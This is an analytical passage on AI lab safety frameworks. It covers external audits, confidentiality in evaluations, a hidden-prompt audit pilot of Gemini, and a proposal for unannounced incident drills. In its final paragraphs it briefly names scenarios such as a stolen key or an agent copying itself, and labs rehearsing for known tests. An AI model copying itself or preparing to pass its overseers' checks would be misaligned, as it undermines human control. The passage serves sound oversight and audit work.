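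The paper defends giving unpublished commitments a low score, whatever happens in private, on the grounds that companies ought to publish them. This is persuasive for a promise the public needs to rely on, such as a deadline for warning victims, but less so for details that would help an attacker. The paper also accepts that vague wording can be reasonable while companies are still learning which safeguards work. That is a weak excuse for vague incident procedures, because a lab can decide who is on call at weekends without knowing what its next model will be capable of.

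An outside audit could correct both kinds of error, because an auditor can compare the text with what staff actually do. The paper suggests that audits could hold companies to account even without firm public promises. The audits companies have promised so far would do only part of this. G42 commits to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic commits to outside reviews about once a year, but limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written its incident procedures without asking whether they would stop a model in time. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, score 0% for internal audit.

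Confidentiality is the main practical obstacle. A lab doesn't want to share its weights or security arrangements, and an auditor doesn't want to reveal its tests, since the lab could then prepare for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI, tried to solve this problem. In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google never saw.

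Usually, an evaluator sends its questions to a lab's machines in readable form, and the lab could keep them. The lab could instead give the evaluator a copy of the weights, but this almost never happens. In the AVERI pilot, each side hid its material from the other. Google could conceal only agreed parts of the code, and the hardware proved which program it was running. A technical report by thirty authors, led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, explains the method. The pilot left some things unverified, and the result still depends partly on trusting Google.

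The pilot tested a model, whereas someone auditing a response plan would want to see the duty roster, the alert thresholds, the records of earlier shutdowns and the list of what each agent can access. Most of this requires no special hardware. An auditor who had signed a confidentiality agreement could read it in the lab's offices, as financial auditors read a company's accounts.

Hiding the test from the company would still be useful for drills, because staff can rehearse the answer if the lab chooses the scenario. An auditor could prepare several simulated incidents in secret and start one without warning in an isolated copy of the lab's systems. The lab would need to agree on safety limits beforehand, but only the auditor would know whether the problem was a faulty update, a stolen key or an agent copying itself. The published result could give only the type of incident and the number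 of minutes until someone stopped it.

The lab would also have to let the auditor publish unfavorable findings. None of the twelve companies promises in its framework that outside evaluators may report their findings without interference, and all twelve score 0% on that criterion.
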